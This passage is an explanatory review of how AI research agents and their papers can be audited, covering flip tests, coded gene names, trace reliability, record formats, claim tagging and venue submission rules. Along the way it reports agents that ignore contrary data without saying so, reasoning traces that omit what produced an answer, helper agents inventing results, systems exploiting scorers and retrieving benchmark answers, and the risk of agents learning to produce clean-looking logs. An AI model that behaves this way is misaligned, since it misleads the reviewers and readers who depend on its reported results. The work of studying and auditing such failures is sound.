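The last row shows the flip test. If an answer comes from the data, it should change when the data support a different answer. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents switched to the answer the flipped data supported in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The harmless changes altered answers no more often than repeating a run did, so the agents weren't just reacting to edited files.

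Zhang and Li combine these results in a stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also follows the flip and, when the evidence is removed, either changes its answer or reports that the data are insufficient. The Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41% by this standard. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model on the original questions but had the highest strict score, at 56%, possibly because it had less knowledge to rely on.

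Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. A biologist who saw PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, in blood vessels would suspect a mix-up in the files, probably correctly. But she would mention it, and most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often, 67% of the time.

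### Hiding the gene names

The agents might have missed the flips because they were poor at analysing the data, or because they already had an answer in mind. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code. They used the same codes in the data, the question and the answer options, so the evidence was unchanged but knowing about PECAM1 no longer helped.

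| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the flipped evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit still earned after the evidence was withdrawn | 79% | 52% |
| Met the stricter standard | 39% | 69% |

With the gene names replaced by codes, accuracy on the original data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. They also nearly always followed the flipped data. This is strong evidence that prior knowledge had been overriding the data, though the codes also removed other hints about what the genes do. The 52% in the third row probably reflects the multiple-choice format, which lets an agent find the answer by ruling out the other options.

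Research papers don't usually force a choice among four answers, so these rates may not apply to them. When Zhang and Li offered "the provided data are insufficient" as an option, credit on the withdrawn data fell by more than half. But AI scientist systems often work on well-known problems where the model already has a strong expectation, so a recalled answer can be mistaken for a discovery.

An auditor could adapt the idea to the complaints paper by swapping the scores of the baseline and the new method before the system writes its conclusion. A system that still reported an improvement would not be using its results. Testing other claims takes more work, because someone has to design each edit, confirm the new correct answer and pay for another run. Auditors also have to hide the edits carefully. During development, an agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed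 file.

### When the trace leaves out the reason

On the tendon question, Opus 5.5 gave the same answer in all three repeats with the gene deleted and with its values swapped, so its answer didn't depend on the analysis in its trace. A trace on the original data would still look reassuring, because the model did carry out the analysis, and did so in a way that Zhang and Li describe as the work of a careful analyst.

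Zhang and Li also cite research from 2023 and 2025 showing that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produced its answer. Their own experiment tracks the model's behavior, so they can't observe its reasons directly. On the original data, memory and analysis point to the same gene, and both may have contributed to the model's answer.

Stated reasons are still worth reading. The agent claimed that the data fully supported its answer in only 13% of runs that kept the original answer after a flip, compared with 84% of runs that followed the flip. An auditor could reasonably start with the claims the agent seemed unsure about.

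An auditor model that knows the expected answer can favor runs that ignore their data. Zhang and Li gave model judges a shortened trace of a run on flipped data, along with the official answer for the original data. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, a run that followed the flipped data had a 12% chance of outscoring one that ignored it. Telling the judge that matching the official answer wasn't enough raised this to 83%.

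Traces can also be incomplete. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misuse that never appears in the logs. In the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught each one. If the main agent missed a false result and the system saved only the main agent's messages, that result would look like any other. People or systems may also conceal faults deliberately, and an audit that relies on the record is poorly suited to finding them.

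### What does a clean audit certify?

An audit that misses some faults can still be worth doing. Luo and colleagues' auditor model used code and logs to find real faults, even though it could not detect others.

A rough calculation shows both the benefit and the limit. Suppose 30% of papers have a fault that the records could reveal, 20% have one that they couldn't, and the two occur independently. Before any audit, 56% of the papers are sound (0.7 × 0.8). If an audit catches 80% of the visible faults and raises no false alarms, 76% of the papers pass, and the share of these that are sound is

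0.56 / 0.76 ≈ 74%

A perfect audit of the records would raise the share of passing papers that are sound to only 80%, because the rest would have faults that the records don't show. Raising it further requires other checks, such as testing the result on fresh data or having an expert in the exact question review the paper.

The stronger objection is that passing an audit may do harm. Readers may check a certified paper less carefully, and submitters may move towards practices that the audit can't detect, most obviously discarding runs, which takes no skill and leaves the submitted log looking clean. Wording the certificate narrowly is a sensible response to these risks. They are a weak reason to stop auditing, because the visible faults would then get through as well.

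Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a repository can pass their auditing system's consistency checks and still contain flawed assumptions, unsuitable experiments or wrong conclusions. An auditor should therefore certify only that it found no conflict between the paper and the code, logs and results it examined from the submitted run. It should also report its error rates and list the checks it performed. It should not certify that the finding is true or that the submitted run was the only one.

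## What must be recorded for an audit to work?

An auditor can be unable to find the evidence against a false claim even when the trace contains it. In the planted-error test on variable stars, the same auditor models checked three research agents' reports against each agent's own records, and the auditors' success depended on how the agent had organized its files.

### Three ways to keep the same kind of record

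DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis through a series of queries, which are tasks handed to helper agents. After every query, the system saves the state of the run both as a file for software and as a readable page with the query and its result. It also keeps the code, data and figures in Git, which stores earlier versions of files, and labels each version with its round and query. An auditor who doubts a number can trace it from the round's report to the query behind it, then to the code as it was at that point. The system also keeps each round's report from before and after merging it into long-term memory, so an auditor can check what was lost in the merge.

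The other two agents left less orderly records. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that runs for up to 12 hours, alternating parallel data analyses with literature searches. That system left the fifty bundles mentioned earlier, and the general coding agent left a single unstructured directory.

Three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, audited the records. On DiscoveryAgent's records, Sol reached an F1 of 0.965, which corresponds to missing about one planted error in 25 and raising about one false alarm. Terra and Luna came close. All three scored lower on the other two sets of records, and Terra and Luna fell further than Sol. Well-organized records therefore seem to matter most when the auditor is a weaker model, as a cheaper one may be.

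*DiscoveryAgent* describes four planted errors that auditors missed in the other agents' records:

| Record | Planted error | Auditors who caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage in one color band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a second file that the dataset summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's printed output, not in the main results table |
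| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed scores from different versions of the model |
| Coding agent | Warning about reused validation data removed | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

The last error, a deleted caveat, is the most worrying. The agent had used its validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and its report originally warned about this. Without the warning, a reader would trust the score. An auditor can search the files for a changed number, but to notice a missing caveat it has to work out from the experiments what the report should have disclosed.

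The counts are all multiples of three, probably because each of the three models audited every version of the report that contained the error. If so, the missed warning is a single planted error that three related models overlooked, which is instructive but not enough to estimate how often models miss such errors.

DiscoveryAgent's developers designed the winning format for auditors that search files step by step, as the auditors in this test did. Each agent had also done its own analysis and written its own report, so the auditors were checking different claims. Model graders who didn't know which system a claim came from rated how hard each planted error was to find, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after adjusting for their ratings. But that adjustment can't correct for one investigation being longer or more complicated than another. A cleaner test would store a single run in all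 three formats and give each version to the same auditor.

Step-by-step records also helped an audit find a fault that occurred naturally. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. The audit found that in round 3 the agent had instead grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, such as "CD". This undermined the round's conclusion. A geneticist reading a paper that mentioned only "paralog families" would have had no reason to object.

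### A source for every number

Before ScientistOne drafts any section of a paper, it writes an outline and tags every factual statement with the log line, score file, reference or side experiment that supports it. A program then checks that the main score matches the score of the best run and that every file named in a tag exists. A language model looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and the system rewrites or drops the statements that fail. The system checks the finished draft again, because rewording can introduce new errors.

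For numerical claims, the second check compares the sentence with the log line in its tag. The two matched for 627 of the 639 claims, or 98.1%. Meng and colleagues report this rate only for ScientistOne because no other system they compared produces such tags.

A match is weaker evidence than it sounds because the checker accepts a difference of up to 5% and also searches the three lines before and after the tagged one. Suppose the complaints paper reported 91.2% accuracy and tagged the line for run 4, whose test accuracy was 87.9%. The claim would pass because the difference is 3.3 points, or 3.8% of the logged value. An improvement of 3.3 points is often the entire finding of a machine learning paper. A stricter checker would allow only rounding differences and would also compare the names of the run and the metric.

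Even an exact match shows only that the system recorded the number somewhere before reporting it. This rules out numbers invented during the writing and many copying errors, but not a leak or an unfair comparison. The rule about the best run could also enforce bad practice. In Meng and colleagues' optimization problems, the highest score is the correct one to report, but in the complaints example, a system that defined "best" by test accuracy would have to report run 11.

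Statements about method get a looser check for overlapping wording between the paper and the experiment log. One of the 15 papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Vague praise is also hard to check. Meng and colleagues found that the papers an automated reviewer rejected tended to contain phrases such as "near-optimal", which no log line can confirm or refute.

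ScientistOne removes the tags from the final paper, so readers who want to use the links also need the tagged draft. A venue that collected only the PDF and the code would lose that draft, which is the most useful product of the procedure.

### Links between the source, the method and the conclusion

Numbers are the easiest claims to link to evidence. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* presents Xcientist, a research system that also records such links for ideas and methods. Before each experiment, Xcientist writes a "validation contract" that lists the inputs, permitted changes, required outputs and the tests those outputs must pass. Separate agents inspect the results before the next stage begins, and failed attempts stay in the record.

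The developers audited claims from Xcientist and three other systems on three machine-learning problems. They checked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code that ran was the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. Each check had one of three results: supported, mismatched, or unverifiable because the records didn't settle it. Added up over all the problems and kinds of check, the counts are:

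| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) |

The paper's headline measure adds the last two columns, which makes the other systems look much less accurate than the audit showed them to be. Most of the gap comes from missing evidence. The auditors confirmed only one mismatch for EvoScientist, but they could settle only 55 of its 111 checks, so the number of mismatches among the other 56 is unknown.

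Xcientist's developers chose the categories and ran the audit with a fixed budget, which favors records that are quick to search. The systems also made different claims. The result is still plausible because a system that writes down in advance what evidence each claim needs is likely to have that evidence at the end.

A contract can also reveal a gap that the system failed to fill. Xcientist's memory tool for language-model agents raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64% fewer tokens per question. However, nobody had measured the effect of switching off some of its components. The records therefore support the claim that the whole tool works better, but they don't show which parts produced the gain.

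### Standard fields and sealed plans

Auditors would save time if every system recorded its steps in the same form. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* provides a public set of 558 agent runs with nine fields for every step. These include the agent's thoughts, tool calls, observations, errors, stated confidence and what triggered any revision. The tasks come from drug discovery, materials science, genomics and the analysis of scientific literature.

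Three leading models succeeded on 84–89% of the tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08. Someone who saw only the final answers would have judged the models about equally reliable. The dataset's description also lists 83.6% of GPT-5.4's errors as reasoning errors. That percentage can't come from the same count, because an average of 0.08 errors over 124 runs is about ten errors, and 83.6% of ten is not a whole number.

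The fields for errors and revisions would be the most useful in an audit, because an auditor can use them to find where an agent changed course. The fields for thoughts and confidence are the agent's own account, so they have the same weaknesses as other stated reasons.

A standard trace records what an agent did but may not record what it had planned to do. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, commit to the plan in advance by registering a digital fingerprint of each plan, script and data source before the main test. They record later changes in a list that people can add to but not rewrite, and a script, rather than a person, inserts the numbers into the paper.

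Zhou and Yu tried this procedure on a study of Chinese provincial funding guidelines. The study's preregistered test failed, and the team withdrew the claim it was meant to support, as the study's stopping rule required. This was one project in one laboratory, and Zhou and Yu were observing their own work. They do not claim that the procedure improves research.

Other projects could easily copy one of their smaller rules. A missing value must have a code that distinguishes data that someone failed to collect, data that don't apply, data that haven't arrived yet and results that failed a check. Nobody may replace the missing value with a zero. In the audit of 75 papers, such a code would have distinguished AutoResearchClaw's crashed programs from false claims.

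### What venues ask for

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the code and complete logs with every AI-generated paper. None of the schemes described earlier requires authors to submit every attempt and the agent's full trace. MLSys 2026 came closest by reviewing training logs, but only some authors supplied them.

Requiring authors to submit their files and records would not be enough, since nearly all the submissions in the Carnegie Mellon study had missing or inadequate files or records despite the study's requirements. A venue also needs a program that rejects incomplete submissions on the day they arrive, while the authors can still find the files.

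Zhou and Yu note that such reforms tend to arrive long after they become technically possible. Researchers proposed reviewing studies without seeing the results as early as the 1960s. Zhou and Yu suspect that the main obstacle was the unpaid work of keeping records, and that language models now do much of this work cheaply. They argue for this but haven't measured it.

### Objections to a submission rule

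Reviewers already have too much to read, and a rule of this kind would add millions of lines. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the real cost of checking a machine-written report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, rather than reading. If they are right, a large package with links is less work than a small one without them. For the complaints paper, an invented entry in a list of claims might look like this:

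```
claim:     shuffling raises test accuracy to 91.2%
source:    run 11, log line 214, code version 7c1e
test rows: 500 of 5000
selected:  highest test_acc of 9 finished runs
baseline:  run 1, test rows 5000
```

An auditor could spot both of the paper's faults without opening the log. The auditor would still have to sample the parts of the record that no checklist entry mentions, as with any checklist that a system fills in itself.

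Some data can't leave the hospital or company that holds them. Researchers can still submit the code, the row counts and a fingerprint of each data file, and someone with permission can check that the fingerprints match the data and run the program. A fingerprint can leak information when the content is short enough to guess, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of likely guesses and compare them. Zhou and Yu therefore leave their lists of sensitive words out of the fingerprinted files. Fingerprinting each short complaint separately might also be unsafe, though a single fingerprint for all 50,000 complaints would be safe. Everyone without access has to trust the person who ran the check, so the audit is weaker, but it is still much better than none.

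Companies that sell research agents may not want to publish their prompts or source code. A venue mostly needs the records of the run, which customers can receive without getting the prompts or code. For example, DiscoveryAgent's developers could use Kosmos only through a website but still found that it had retrieved benchmark answers. The choice between runs is harder to audit in a closed system, because an auditor needs to know what input the model making the choice received. The company could export that input and the model's output without revealing the rest of the system.

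Authors could also edit the records before submitting them. A file's fingerprint can reveal this, because it changes completely if even one character of the file changes. But someone who controls both the file and the list of fingerprints can replace both. Zhou and Yu found related problems in their own system. In one version, an entry in a live record had been rewritten in place. In another, they could alter the last entry without either of their two audits detecting the change, because no later entry depended on it. The simplest defense is to send the fingerprints to the venue, or another outsider, during the research. This proves that the file hasn't changed since that date, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

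The hardest problem is a system that learns to produce clean-looking logs. If developers reward a system for passing audits, it may commit fewer faults or merely leave less evidence of them. When Meng and colleagues let ScientistOne test more versions of each solution on the table-rearranging task, more of the solutions exploited the scorer: almost none with up to four scored versions, about half with eight, and about 70% with 20. These figures come from single runs and concern scores, not logs, but systems would probably also exploit an audit they could retry many times.

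Records are harder to falsify if the software that runs the agent logs commands, opened files, downloads and scores, and stores them where the agent can't write. DiscoveryAgent applies this idea to its auditors, which can read the original files but have to save any new analysis elsewhere. Venues can also keep some checks secret and re-run a few randomly chosen papers. These measures don't stop a developer who controls the recording software from cheating, so a venue that suspects fraud would have to run the system on its own machines.

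### A minimal submission

Most of the items below already exist when a run ends, so the main task is to save them before someone deletes the directory.

| Item | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| The exact code behind each reported result, with its software versions | A method that differs from the description, or a result typed into the program |
| The data, or their fingerprints and row counts, with the script that prepared them | Trimmed or invented data, and leaks that entered during preparation |
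| A list of every attempt, including crashes, with settings and all scores | Reporting the luckiest run, or a score from the wrong one |
| The input and output of each step that chose between attempts | Selection by test score |
| The plan as it stood before the main test, with dated changes | Experiments that never ran, and metrics changed after the result |
| The trace of all agents, including helpers, recorded by the surrounding software | Downloaded test data, invented checks and ignored contrary results |
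| Predictions for every test example | A flattering metric, since an auditor can calculate the others |
| A list linking each main claim and caveat to its run and file | Unsupported numbers, unfair comparisons and missing warnings |

A venue that can't demand all of this should start with the list of attempts and the links for the main claims. These take up little space and would have exposed both faults in the complaints paper. The venue should also ask authors to state how many other runs they made on the same question. The submitted files can't confirm that number, but a false statement would give the venue clear grounds for retracting the paper.
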